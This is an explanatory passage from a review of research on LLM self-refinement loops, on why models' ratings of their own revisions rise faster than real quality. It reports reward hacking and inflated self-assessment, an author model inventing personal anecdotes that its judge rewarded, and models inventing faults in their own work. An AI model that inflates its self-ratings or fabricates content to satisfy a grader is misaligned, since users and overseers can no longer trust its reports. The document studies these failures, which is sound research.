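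Later work separates meaning from style more clearly. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models translate literary texts and revise their own translations, and hired professional translators to mark the errors. They tested two prompts, one that simply asked for a better translation and one that asked the model to list the errors first, which is closer to the loop of Xu and colleagues. The table shows how the human scores changed from the first draft. Each score runs from 0 to 100, and the overall score is not an average of the others.

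| Model | Overall, plain request | Accuracy, plain request | Overall, errors listed first | Accuracy, errors listed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +12.2 | +3.0 | +8.4 | +4.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | +4.4 | −2.3 | +3.3 | −1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +7.8 | −0.6 | +1.7 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | +5.6 | −1.2 | +5.5 | −0.6 |

Overall quality rose in every case, but accuracy fell slightly for three of the four models. With the plain request, GPT-5.2 gained 6.5 points for style and terminology and lost 1.2 for accuracy. Tan and colleagues also found that models were no more likely to change the words they had been least confident about when drafting. They conclude that a model rewrites the whole text towards the kind of language it prefers instead of finding and repairing errors.

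So quality does not always stay flat during refinement. *Please Translate Again* (2025) also reports consistent gains on trained metrics when GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash revised their translations. Results on other tasks look more like those for Yoruba. On *RefineBench* (2025), which checks answers against a list of criteria, 4.7% of Llama-3.1-70B's answers passed at the first attempt and 4.6% at the fifth.

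The objection doesn't explain the widening gap, though. For GPT-4's self-bias to have stayed constant, its Yoruba translations would have had to improve by about 6.4 points on average, equivalent to removing more than one major error per sentence. The human rater found no improvement. With only 50 sentences, a real gain of a point or two could have gone unnoticed, but a gain of six points probably would not have.

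The objection partly applies to the human scores too, because the rater compared each translation with the English reference and not with the Yoruba. If the Yoruba sentence differs in meaning from its reference, a faithful translation loses points. But a person can see that "Currently" and "At this point" mean the same, and any mismatch between source and reference was present in both round 0 and round 10.

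### Texts that must use 30 words

The word-coverage task needs no references, since a string search can check whether all the words are there. Unlike in translation, the loop clearly helped. GPT-3.5 covered every word in only about 2% of its first drafts and in about 20% of its texts by round 5. The opening prompt already told the model to include exact matches for all the words, so Huang and colleagues' criticism of the original Self-Refine prompts doesn't apply here.

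But self-rated coverage rose much faster than true coverage, so self-bias grew even though the texts were improving. GPT-3.5's self-bias jumped around round 5. GPT-4 began with about 40% of its texts complete and had a higher self-bias in the early rounds than the other two models, despite having less room to overrate itself. Xu and colleagues explain that GPT-4 struggled to find its few remaining omissions, while GPT-3.5 and Gemini had left out so many words that the omissions were easy to spot.

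This effect can be strong. If each of the 30 words has an 88% chance of being included, independently of the others, about 2% of texts will include all 30, and the average text will be missing three or four. If the chance is 97%, about 40% of texts will include all 30, and the average text will be missing about one.

Now suppose the grader detects each missing word half the time and fails a text if it detects any. It will pass about one in a thousand texts with ten missing words, but half of the texts with only one.

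| Chance that a word gets in | Texts that are complete | Texts that the grader passes | Self-bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 2.2% | 15.6% | 0.13 |
| 95% | 21.5% | 46.8% | 0.25 |
| 97% | 40.1% | 63.5% | 0.23 |

The grader is equally careful in all three rows. But from the first row to the second, self-bias nearly doubles, and the share of texts that pass rises by 31 points while the share of complete texts rises by 19. The third row, which resembles GPT-4's starting point, has a higher self-bias than the first, which resembles GPT-3.5's. Both patterns in the experiment can therefore arise without the model becoming more lenient, because the texts become harder to grade as they improve.

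This can't be the whole explanation, because a grader like this would stop inflating its ratings further once coverage stopped rising. Any later growth needs another cause. Real graders also report omissions that don't exist, as in the example of the bull on the lawn, where the revision was a word-for-word copy of the text it should have corrected.

True coverage levelled off after about five rounds for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Earlier results on this task in *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) also show shrinking gains. The average score over three models rose from 29.0 to 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7, so each round added about half as much as the one before. A higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better text. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (2024) reports that refinement on this task often just makes the sentence longer, with each revision building on the last.

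### Mathematics and the majority vote

For problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions, Xu and colleagues replaced written feedback with a vote. The model wrote a solution, then ten more, and the most common answer among the ten became the proposed answer. If the proposed answer matched the current one, the current answer got a self-rating of 1 and stayed. If not, the current answer got a 0 and the proposed answer replaced it. Self-bias here is the share of answers that agree with the vote minus the share that are correct.

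Self-bias and skewness rose over the rounds for all three models. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that a model favours certain lines of reasoning, so its separate attempts share the same mistakes and the vote confirms them.

Such a vote can widen the gap even if accuracy doesn't change. Suppose that every problem has one right answer and one tempting wrong answer. The model picks the right answer 70% of the time on half of the problems, and the wrong one 70% of the time on the other half. The more common answer wins about 90% of votes, with ties broken at random. Half of the first answers are correct, but the vote matches 66% of all first answers, so the self-bias is 0.16. After one round, every current answer is the winner of a vote, and a second vote matches it 82% of the time. Accuracy is still 50%, because the gains on the first half of the problems cancel the losses on the second,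 so self-bias has doubled to 0.32.

In this example all the growth comes in the first round, because each later vote is a fresh sample from the same model. A gap that kept widening over many rounds would need another cause, such as later attempts depending on earlier ones. A rising self-rating in this experiment may also mean only that the answers have become more consistent. Because the model never reads and overrates its own solution, as it does with a translation, the mathematics result is weaker evidence of inflated self-assessment than the translation result.

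A model's written feedback on its own mathematics can be so favorable at the start that the gap has little room to widen. When Madaan and colleagues tested self-refinement on school mathematics problems, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good in 94% of cases, although only 74.8% of its first answers were correct. Counting that feedback as approval gives a self-bias of about 0.19 before any revision, out of a possible 0.25. Refinement then raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, to 75.0%.

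## What do human raters find in other revision loops?

Pan and colleagues tested for reward hacking in a loop that revises essays, and they collected far more human ratings than the Yoruba check, which used a single rater. They started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. A language model revised each essay five times, and 23 hired annotators scored the results.

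The 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were run in separate loops. In each loop, the same model acted as a judge, which scored the current essay and wrote feedback, and as an author, which rewrote the essay. The loops had no rule for accepting or rejecting a rewrite. The prompts required the judge to suggest improvements even to a good essay, and the author to edit the essay instead of copying it.

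The judge and the annotators used the same rubric, giving 1 to 10 points for style (voice and organisation), depth (reflection on the experience), details (vividness and development) and conventions (grammar, punctuation and editing), and then an overall score. Pan and colleagues ran the loop on every essay four times, varying how many past rounds the author and the judge could see, producing 92 sequences of essays for each model.

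The annotators were native English speakers who had a humanities degree or taught a humanities subject. Three of them scored each essay. Annotators saw the essays in random order, and none saw two versions from the same sequence.

### One essay, three scores

The first score came from the judge inside the loop, whose prompt included earlier essays and feedback. The second came from the same model with the same instructions, but in a fresh context containing only one essay. The third came from the annotators, who also saw one essay at a time. If both of the model's scores are higher than the human one, the model may be more lenient than people. If only the in-loop score is higher, something about taking part in the loop inflates it.

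GPT-3.5's scores fit the second case. Inside the loop, it scored the original essays about as people did. Its scores then rose well above the human ones and stayed high, while the human scores fell at the last revision. In a fresh context, its scores stayed close to the human ones. GPT-3.5 could therefore grade these essays much as people did, at least on average, but not while it was helping to revise them.

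GPT-4 also overrated its revisions, but the human scores rose in the later rounds, so the two did not move in opposite directions.

Conventions was the only item on which both GPT-3.5's in-loop scores and the human scores kept rising. On style, depth and details, the human scores levelled off after one revision or fell in the last few. The Yoruba translations similarly became more fluent, but the mistakes remained.

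Two sequences that Pan and colleagues published in full suggest what the judge was rewarding. The table shows the judge's average score across all items, including originality, a fifth item on these score sheets.

| Version | GPT-3.5, essay on leadership | GPT-4, essay on happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| Revision 1 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Revision 2 | 8.6 | 9.2 |
| Revision 3 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
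| Revision 4 | 8.6 | 9.8 |
| Revision 5 | 8.0 | 9.8 |

The leadership essay is about a student whose choral speaking team doesn't turn up for practice. GPT-3.5's first revision mostly reworded the story without adding events, yet the score for details rose from 5 to 8. The third revision copied the second word for word, despite the instruction not to copy, but the judge's average score fell from 8.6 to 8.0. A half-point change in a single rating can therefore be just noise.

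GPT-4's judge asked for personal anecdotes in the essay on happiness. The author had no information about the applicant's life, so it made some up. The second revision added a lonely semester "during my college years", which is implausible in a college application essay, and the third added a best friend called Lisa, a successful lawyer. The judge praised both stories and gave the third revision full marks on every item.

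Human raters could miss this kind of invention. The rubric doesn't cover whether an essay is true, and an annotator who saw only one version could not know that the original did not mention Lisa. Human raters can therefore also overrate a revision when its faults are apparent only by comparison with the earlier text.

### How much history the author and judge share

In the four settings, the author and the judge each saw either one or three past rounds.

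| Past rounds the author sees | Past rounds the judge sees | GPT-3.5's in-loop scores against human scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Clear gap |
| 3 | 3 | Larger gap |
| 1 | 3 | No statistically significant gap |
| 3 | 1 | No statistically significant gap |

The amount of history alone can't explain this pattern. In the two mismatched settings, one role sees more history than either role does in the first setting, yet the gap is smaller. Pan and colleagues conclude that sharing context matters more than its length.

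With 23 essays per setting, that conclusion is tentative. If the gap varies from essay to essay with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 95% confidence interval for the average gap is about ±0.6 points. A gap of 0.7 would then be significant and a gap of 0.5 would not, although they differ by only 0.2 points. Showing that sharing matters requires testing the difference between settings directly, and the interval for that difference would be wider, about ±0.9 points if the gaps in the two settings are unrelated. Pan and colleagues plot their scores but don't give such a test. The 92 sequences are also not independent cases, because they all start from the same 23 essays.

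The evidence that GPT-3.5 inflates its scores is stronger, because the inflation appears in both settings with equal histories and the fresh-context scores provide a control.

The result on shared history is hard to reconcile with the translation experiments, however, because there the model's ratings climbed even though it saw no history when it graded. Shared history therefore can't be necessary for inflation, even if it makes inflation worse. The two loops also differ in that only the translation loop had an acceptance rule.

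If shared history does make inflation worse, it could be a problem for some newer systems that deliberately keep a full record. *MaRGen* (Koshkin, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet to both write and review market reports, and both roles see all the earlier reviews. The loop stops after four rounds, or sooner if the reviewer gives 10 out of 10 for clarity and layout, so inflated scores could also end it too early.

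### Advice for rice growers

Human scores fell much further in a study of farming advice. In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations*, Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a program to predict rice yields on a Japanese farm. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 a chart of how strongly factors such as temperature and soil carbon affected the predictions, and asked it to write advice for farmers. In each of ten further rounds, Claude wrote code to analyze more of the farm's data, received the results and rewrote its advice.

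New results came in at every round and Claude did not score its own work along the way, so this is not self-refinement in the narrow sense. Afterwards, 12 crop scientists and 14 language models each rated all 11 versions from 1 to 7 on seven criteria, in shuffled order and without being told which round a version came from.

| Raters | Round 0 | Highest average | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop scientists | 3.68 | 4.91 (round 3) | 2.64 |
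| Language models | 4.78 | 6.21 (round 4) | 5.18 |

Claude's advice became more specific in the early rounds. At round 0, it advised shallow flooding "during hot periods". By round 3, it recommended water 3 to 5 cm deep in cool periods, and protective measures if maximum temperatures stayed below 22 °C for more than five days. The scientists' average specificity rating rose by 2.17 points from round 0 to its peak.

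Later rounds added simulations, investment returns and risk estimates, and by round 10 Claude's code had produced more than 90 figures. The scientists rated the final advice a full point below the first version, while the language models still rated it above the first version. The gap between the two groups' ratings grew from 1.10 points to 2.54.

The scientists and the language models disagree partly about length. The scientists' average rating for conciseness fell from a high of 4.83 to 2.33, but the language models' average fell only from 5.93 to 5.14.

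Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote the advice, was also one of the 14 model raters and rated it in a fresh context. One rater in 14 can shift the average on this scale by less than half a point, so Claude's rating of its own advice can't explain the gap at round 0 or round 10. Most of the gap must come from models that had not written the advice, and so reflects general leniency rather than self-bias. That leniency also varied across rounds, so the gap between model and human scores can widen even when most of the judges neither wrote the text nor saw its history.

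Yamaguchi and colleagues checked whether each model's scores peaked within one round of the scientists' scores, on the seven criteria and the overall average. Gemini 3.0 Pro's did in seven of the eight cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in only one, the worst result of all 14 models. Claude's result could be a sign of self-bias, but a model that judges all farming advice poorly, whoever wrote it, would also do badly. The published comparison of individual judges covers only when their scores peaked, not how high they were, so it doesn't give a figure for Claude's self-bias.

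As a group, the language models ranked the rounds in much the same order as the scientists did. The rank correlation for the average score was 0.76, where 1 means identical order, but with only 11 rounds, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.09 to 0.94.

The scientists also rewarded unsupported content. The farm's data contained no prices or costs, yet the scientists' average rating for cost consideration peaked at 4.67 in rounds 7 and 8 and was still 4.50 at round 10. The language models gave up to 6.93 out of 7. The criterion was whether the advice dealt with costs, and it did, much as the essay on happiness contained anecdotes.

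All these ratings concern one sequence of 11 texts that one model wrote about one farm. Ratings from twelve scientists are enough to establish that experts disliked the round 10 text in this sequence, but not that a second run would peak at round 3 again or decline as steeply.

### Does quality always fall in the end?

GPT-4's essays and literary translation are both exceptions to the rise and fall. Tan and colleagues asked professional translators to compare DeepSeek-V3's first drafts with its fourth revisions for about 100 passages translated from English into German or Spanish. The translators did not know which version was which.

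| Quality | Preferred the first draft | No preference | Preferred the fourth revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 15.7% | 34.3% | 50.0% |
| Fluency | 2.0% | 21.6% | 76.5% |
| Style and terminology | 4.9% | 29.4% | 65.7% |

Four rounds of revision clearly did not ruin these translations, though comparing two versions can't show whether an earlier revision was even better. The advantage in accuracy came mostly from Spanish. Excluding ties, the translators preferred the revision in 37 of 40 Spanish passages but only 14 of 27 German ones.

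A more elaborate procedure, in which the models researched, drafted, refined and proofread in separate steps, did worse. Human raters gave the results lower overall scores than the first drafts for all four models tested, by 1.5 to 7.2 points out of 100.

### Loops with a model as reviewer

Human raters can also find that revision improves a text, but by much less than a model's scores suggest. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated scientific peer review with two models from the same family. DeepSeek-V3 revised the papers and DeepSeek-R1 reviewed them. The papers included 22 that the models had written and that had scored below the pass mark of 6 out of 10. One revision raised their average score from 5.79 to 6.09, and all 22 had passed after a second.

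Human annotators then checked the first revisions against the reviewer's complaints. The revisions had improved 81 (47%) of the 174 problems that rewriting could have fixed. Rewriting could not fix another 56, because the simulation ran no experiments and the results in these papers were the model's own predictions.

Some of the rise in scores would probably have occurred without any revision. Li and colleagues revised only papers that had just failed, and some of those will have failed because the reviewer happened to rate them too low. A second review would tend to correct those ratings. Having the reviewer score the unrevised papers again would have shown how much of the 0.30-point rise was due to luck.

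*Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, September 2026) puts both kinds of rating on one scale. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted patents for nine inventions and revised them, and a separate judge agent scored every version from 1 to 10. On the model's fastest setting, the judge's average score rose from 5.43 to 6.71 by round 4 when the drafting model received the judge's report, and to 6.33 when it did not. On a setting with much more reasoning, the average rose from 6.26 to 7.18 with the report and to 6.73 without it.

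A patent attorney independently scored 22 of the study's drafts on the same five criteria. In the table, a correlation of 1 means the judge's scores and the attorney's rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Criterion | Judge's average minus attorney's | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the claims, which define what the patent protects | +0.06 | 0.10 |
| Ability to withstand the patent office's objections | +1.58 | 0.04 |
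| Readiness for filing | +1.57 | 0.21 |
| Quality of the figures | +2.61 | 0.83 |
| Completeness of the technical description | +3.41 | 0.62 |
| Overall | +1.85 | 0.72 |

The judge's scores for the claims appear almost unbiased, but they barely indicate which drafts the attorney thought better. Its scores for the figures are far too high but still rank the drafts well, which makes them more useful for choosing between revisions.

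The comparison with the attorney doesn't separate the rounds, so it can't show whether the 1.85-point gap widened as the judge's scores rose. It also rests on one attorney's opinion. Koike-Akino and colleagues warn that a rising score from the judge does not establish that a professional would see the same improvement.

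## Why does the gap grow?

A model's ratings of its own work could rise faster than the work improves for several reasons. The loop may keep revisions that were rated too high by chance, or whose faults the model reliably overlooks. Revision may hide faults instead of fixing them. If the model can see earlier rounds, they may change how it grades. Any of these can produce the same rise in self-ratings, so telling them apart takes experiments that disable one of them.

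### Keeping the best of several noisy ratings

The acceptance rule can inflate self-ratings even when the model is a fair judge. Imagine that the model keeps rewriting a text without ever changing its quality, *q*. Each rating is *q* plus a random error that averages zero, so no single rating is biased. Write *e*₀ for the error in the draft's rating, *e*₁ for the error in the first revision's rating, and so on. The rule keeps a revision only if its rating beats the current one, so after *r* revisions the kept text has a rating of

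*q* + max(*e*₀, *e*₁, …, *e*ᵣ)

Subtracting *q* leaves the largest of *r* + 1 errors, and the average of that maximum is the self-bias. With one rating it is zero. With more than one it is positive, because the rule discards low errors and keeps high ones. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, self-bias grows like this:

| Revisions | Expected self-bias | Chance that the rule accepts the latest revision |
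|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 0.56σ | 1 in 2 |
| 3 | 1.03σ | 1 in 4 |
| 5 | 1.27σ | 1 in 6 |
| 10 | 1.59σ | 1 in 11 |

This is an illustration, not an estimate for any real model. The first revision produces about a third of the inflation seen after ten. On average, the rule accepts about two of the ten revisions, and these look like progress although nothing has improved.

Translation ratings don't follow a bell curve, since they can't rise above 0 and they move in steps of one or five points. A better illustration is a translation with three major errors, and so a true score of −15, where the model has an independent 46% chance of noticing each error at each reading. Its first rating averages −6.9. If no revision removes any of the errors, the rating of the kept version averages −4.6 after one revision, −1.8 after five and −0.8 after ten.

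In the human check on Yoruba, GPT-4's average self-rating rose from −6.92 to −0.52 over ten rounds, while the human score stayed near −15. The 46% was chosen to match the first rating, so the agreement at round 0 is not evidence, but that choice did not guarantee the agreement at round 10. Luck and selection could therefore account for nearly all of GPT-4's amplification without GPT-4 becoming any more lenient, but only if GPT-4 gets a fresh chance to notice each error every time it reads a new version.

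Once a translation is rated 0, the top of the scale, no revision can beat it. If the model overlooks a translation's errors once and rates it 0, the text and its rating stay the same for all the remaining rounds. In the second illustration, about 85% of the texts have stopped changing by round 10, each with three major errors.

Selection can also accept changes that lower quality. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* describes a change that lowers quality by exactly one standard deviation of the noise in the comparison. The rule accepts such a change about 16% of the time. If the standard deviation is 2 points, an accepted change appears to raise quality by about 1 point on average, although it lowers it by 2.

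The same study found large illusory gains in practice. Qwen3.5-4B repeatedly rewrote its own instructions for two classification tasks, starting from instructions that already worked well. The loop kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of test questions.

| Task and number of questions used for selection | Gain that the loop reported | Gain on 600 other questions |
|---|---|---|
| TREC (types of question), 16 | 12.5 points | −2.2 points |
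| TREC, 256 | 5.4 points | 4.3 points |
| Banking77 (bank customers' requests), 16 | 14.1 points | 0.0 points |
| Banking77, 256 | 3.3 points | 1.8 points |

These are averages over only four runs each, but flattery can't explain them, because the score counted right answers. Testing the first and last instructions on 64 questions the loop had never used removed the exaggeration on average, though a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points.

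### Errors that a second rating repeats

If an instruction scores well on 16 questions by luck, testing it again on the same questions would mostly repeat that result. A language model's rating of a text can contain a similarly persistent error. Part of the rating's error would change if the model rated the text again. The rest is tied to the text and would recur, for instance because the model misunderstands a Yoruba idiom the same way at every reading.

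Selection favours versions for which either part of the rating error happens to be high. If the fleeting part has a standard deviation of 4 points and the lasting part 3, and the two are unrelated, the total has a standard deviation of 5. Ten revisions then produce an expected self-bias of 1.59 × 5, or about 7.9 points. Rating the kept versions again would remove the fleeting part's share of this bias, which is 16/25, and leave about 2.9 points. The lasting part matters less if each revision inherits most of the draft's faults, because an error that affects both versions equally cancels in the comparison.

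Both kinds of error are common. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each on 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the model's own majority verdict. For each model, the verdict never changed on at least eight tasks, and on eight others more than a fifth of the verdicts differed from the majority. Some verdicts changed because the order of the two answers varied between trials. The answers in each pair were close in quality, as successive revisions of a text often are.

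Repeated scoring can reveal lasting error, because averaging the scores doesn't remove it. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models scored student essays in Portuguese and English at least three times each. Averaging two scores was enough to make a model fairly consistent with itself, but on most of the tests, averaging more scores did not make it as accurate as a second trained human rater. On the Portuguese essays, the harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, although all the models agreed with the human ranking about equally well.

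Having the same judge rate a response repeatedly can't reveal this kind of error. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a mistake one judge repeats on one response looks the same as a real difference in that response's quality. Telling the two apart requires a standard outside the judge.

The acceptance rule also depends on the judge's ability to compare similar versions of one text, which agreement with human scores hardly tests. Versions of one text differ much less than students' essays do, so the same amount of error does more harm when a judge compares versions. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, examined 5,000 prompts with four answers each. The judge's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Picking the answer the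 judge scored highest gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect picking would have given.

### Choosing among independent drafts

Xu and colleagues isolated the effect of selection by having a model translate each Yoruba sentence *k* times without revising, rate all the translations and keep the one it rated highest. The table shows the self-bias on the kept translations.

| Translations per sentence (*k*) | Llama 2 7B | Mixtral | DeepSeekMoE |
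|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.75 | 12.4 | 14.8 |
| 4 | 14.1 | 10.1 | 16.1 |
| 8 | 19.8 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| 16 | 20.7 | 16.9 | 18.0 |
| 32 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 18.5 |

In this experiment, the model writes each translation without using criticism or earlier translations, and the one it rates highest is selected. Self-bias still more than doubles for Llama 2 and rises clearly for the other two models. Selection is therefore enough to widen the gap, though the experiment can't show how much selection contributes when the model also revises. It also doesn't separate temporary rating errors from persistent ones, since picking the highest rating favours both.

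Llama 2 has the lowest self-bias of the three models with one translation and the highest with 32. A self-bias of 20.9 is possible only if the true scores of the kept translations average −20.9 or lower, so Llama 2 must have rated very bad translations as nearly perfect. If its single translations were about as bad, it rated those at −12 or lower, which may have been harsher than the other models' initial ratings. But it still rated some bad translations highly, and a larger pool was more likely to contain one of them.

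Mixtral's dip at *k* = 4 is harder to interpret. Adding candidates to a pool can't lower the highest rating in it, so self-bias can fall only if the quality of the chosen translation rises more than its rating. Picking the best of four may have improved Mixtral's translations slightly. The dip could also be chance, particularly if each pool size used newly sampled translations, and the published table has no confidence intervals.

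Xu and colleagues ran this test because of self-rewarding, a method in which a model rates its own outputs and then trains on the ones it rated highest. They expected this training to increase self-bias further, but they did not train a model in this experiment.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) trained models repeatedly on their own outputs to find out whether other traits compound. They gave a model one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism or pessimism about Nvidia's shares. They then trained a second model on the first one's outputs, a third on the second one's, and so on. GPT-4o-mini scored each model's trait from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted a rise of at least 15 points in the fourth cycle or later as amplification.

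When each new model started from the same original model and simply imitated its predecessor, the trait mostly held steady or faded. It grew in 12 of the 270 trials that used documents as training material. With chat replies, any growth usually disappeared when the researchers repeated the run with a different random seed.

Traits grew reliably only under continual preference training, in which each cycle started from the previous model's weights and trained the model to prefer the previous model's replies to the original model's. Restarting each cycle from the original model mostly stopped the growth, and the one exception stopped growing after the second cycle.

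The seven traits did not include leniency towards one's own work, and no model used its own ratings to choose its training examples. The result still suggests that a model's self-bias need not compound just because the model trains on its own outputs. Self-rewarding training that continues from the latest weights would be closer to the case in which traits did compound.

### Corrections that remove the complaint but not the error

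In a revision loop, the model rewrites whatever its feedback criticised, so the rating can rise for reasons other than luck. If a rewritten phrase is still wrong but the model no longer detects the error, the rating can go up even though the error remains. Xu and colleagues call such changes false positive corrections.

The Yoruba scores allow a rough estimate of the scale. If every error GPT-4 listed was real, the growth in its self-bias means that the errors it missed were worth about 6.5 points more per translation at the end of the ten rounds than at the start.

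That doesn't explain why GPT-4 missed the errors. Rewording may have hidden them, or GPT-4 may have overlooked them by chance in a version that the rule then kept. The mouse sentence could be an example of either, because a single rating doesn't show whether GPT-4 would have objected to the last version if it had rated it again.

The two mechanisms should affect a second rating differently. When the model reads the text again, a high score should fall if it came from a careless reading but stay high if it came from misleading wording.

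Mistaken criticism can also widen the gap. If the model wrongly marks a correct phrase as a major error, it deducts five points. It restores those points once it no longer marks the reworded phrase as an error, even if the new phrase is worse. In this case the first rating is too low, and the final rating is either too high or closer to the truth by accident.

Models do invent faults when they review their own work. *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of reasoning about materials science, had five models that did not reason at length before answering review their answers. The reviews made 342 answers worse and 233 better. Of the right answers that became wrong, 69.6% did so because the model found a problem that did not exist. These figures measure accuracy, not self-ratings, so they show that false complaints are common but not how much they contribute to self-bias.

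Models are much better at repairing faults than at finding them. *RefineBench* repeated its self-refinement test but gave the model the full list of criteria for a good answer. By the fifth attempt, Llama-3.1-70B scored 43.6 percentage points higher with the list than without it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 44.5 points higher. A model that can revise this well will usually satisfy a complaint, whether or not the complaint identifies the real problem.

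A false correction can also leave the source of an error in place. *FoE* (2026) studied this in the long chains of reasoning that some models write before they answer. Correcting a late mistake left the earlier mistake that caused it in the text, where it led to new ones. Correcting the earliest mistake greatly reduced the number of later ones. In the mouse sentence, the underlying mistake is the misreading of who recovered from diabetes, and each rewording repeats it.

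*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) states the general principle that a process seeking a high score ends up following the grader's boundary between good and bad work rather than the task's. It can raise its score most easily where the two boundaries differ. The paper also describes developers who tried to change a grader's boundary by tightening the instructions for a model that judged code quality. After four rounds, the model's agreement with experts on 54 code collections had not improved. Agreement finally improved when they made the model write its reasons before its score.

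In the patent experiment by Koike-Akino and colleagues, scores rose even when the model revised without seeing the judge's report. On the fastest setting, they rose about 70% as much without the report as with it, so most of the rise did not require knowing the judge's complaints. With much more reasoning, they rose about half as much without the report as with it. Scores without the report rose most at the start and then levelled off, while scores with it were still rising in round 4.

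The patent attorney's scores don't distinguish between the two conditions, so the extra gain with the report could be real improvement, false correction or a mixture. An outside score for each version in both conditions would show which it is.

### What the model sees when it grades

Selection and false corrections can widen the gap even when the judge sees no earlier rounds. Pan and colleagues suspected that seeing earlier rounds also widens it by itself. Their essay loop differs from the translation loop in almost every relevant way.

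| | Translation loop | Essay loop |
|---|---|---|
| Which revisions survive | Only those with a higher self-rating | All of them |
| Earlier rounds visible to the judge | None | One or three |
| How the judge rates | Lists errors, which cost one or five points each | Gives scores from 1 to 10 |
| Whether the judge may find no fault | Yes | No, it must suggest improvements |
| Growth of the gap | Large, until ratings were almost perfect | Clear for GPT-3.5 when author and judge saw equal histories, weaker for GPT-4 |

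Neither selection nor shared history can explain the gap in both loops, because the essay loop had no acceptance rule, which selection requires, and the translation loop hid the history.

In the essay study's control, GPT-3.5 rated the essays in a fresh context, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. This is evidence against false corrections as the explanation for the gap in both loops, although both revise in response to criticism and so could in principle produce them. A revision that hides its faults should also fool a fresh copy of the same judge, which misses the same faults.

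The control also counts against the explanation that Pan and colleagues favour. They suggest that the author and the judge, being the same model, take the same shortcuts, which moves the essays towards text that both misjudge. If shared shortcuts were the only cause, the fresh copy would have misjudged the essays too, so something in the conversation must have changed how the judge applied the rubric. The gap in GPT-3.5's essays therefore probably comes from the conversation history, and the gap in the translations probably comes from some mixture of selection and false corrections.

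How history raises the scores is unclear. A judge that can see its own advice may reward the author for following it, as the judge of the happiness essay did when it asked for anecdotes and then praised invented ones. But there was no significant gap when the judge saw three past rounds, including its own advice, and the author saw only one. With 23 essays per setting, this difference between settings may be unreliable.

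Visible history can also lower ratings, as the made-up low scores did in the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues. Across 192,000 calls to eight models, the effect was large enough to change decisions. The share of texts that reached the pass mark fell by 22 percentage points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and by 14 for GPT-4.1.

When the prompt includes an earlier score, GPT-4.1 sometimes moves its grade towards that score and sometimes only becomes stricter. It gave one piece of creative writing an average of 5.00 out of 5 when the prompt contained no history, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision, and 4.36 when the prompt also included an attempt number and an earlier score. Whether that earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9 made little difference. On a summary, however, each extra point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's grade by about 0.27 points.

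Seeing an earlier verdict can also make a judge less likely to notice mistakes. Kapetanovic and colleagues gave 222 marketing messages that another model had put in the wrong category to GPT-4.1. It corrected the category for 21.6% of them when it could not see the earlier choice and 11.3% when it could.

These results don't contradict the essay study. The made-up scores came without written feedback, and all of them were below the pass mark because the experiment imitated a system that stops revising a text once it passes. The experiment therefore didn't test whether a high earlier score would raise later ones. If models do move towards earlier scores, letting the judge see them should slow the rise in ratings after a harsh start and make it harder for ratings to fall after a generous one.

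### A score that rises while quality falls

Every mechanism so far has depended on a judge that makes mistakes. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) proves that a loop can go wrong even when its score contains no noise and the judge measures exactly what it is meant to.

The paper's first theorem concerns programs that propose changes to themselves and an automatic gate that accepts or rejects each change. If the programs can do anything a computer can do, no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and nothing else. The proof constructs a program that runs the gate on itself, then gives a wrong answer if the gate accepts it and a right answer if the gate rejects it, so the gate's decision is wrong either way.

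A time limit on each test removes this obstacle, because the gate can then simply run every candidate and compare the results. But the gate now measures only what a program achieves within the limit. Moser and colleagues show what can go wrong with a series of programs that face a fixed set of tasks. With six tasks, the series looks like this:

| Accepted updates | Right within the limit | Right but too late | Wrong | Score that the gate sees | True score |
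|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update makes one slow answer fast and another slow answer wrong. The gate measures only the gain, so it accepts all three updates, and the program loses half of its ability. With more tasks, this pattern can continue for longer.

In this example, the gate's score for the program starts 6 points too low and ends exactly right, so the gap rises by 2 points per update but never becomes positive. Amplification in this sense can occur without inflated ratings, as it did in the early rounds when Gemini translated from Javanese.

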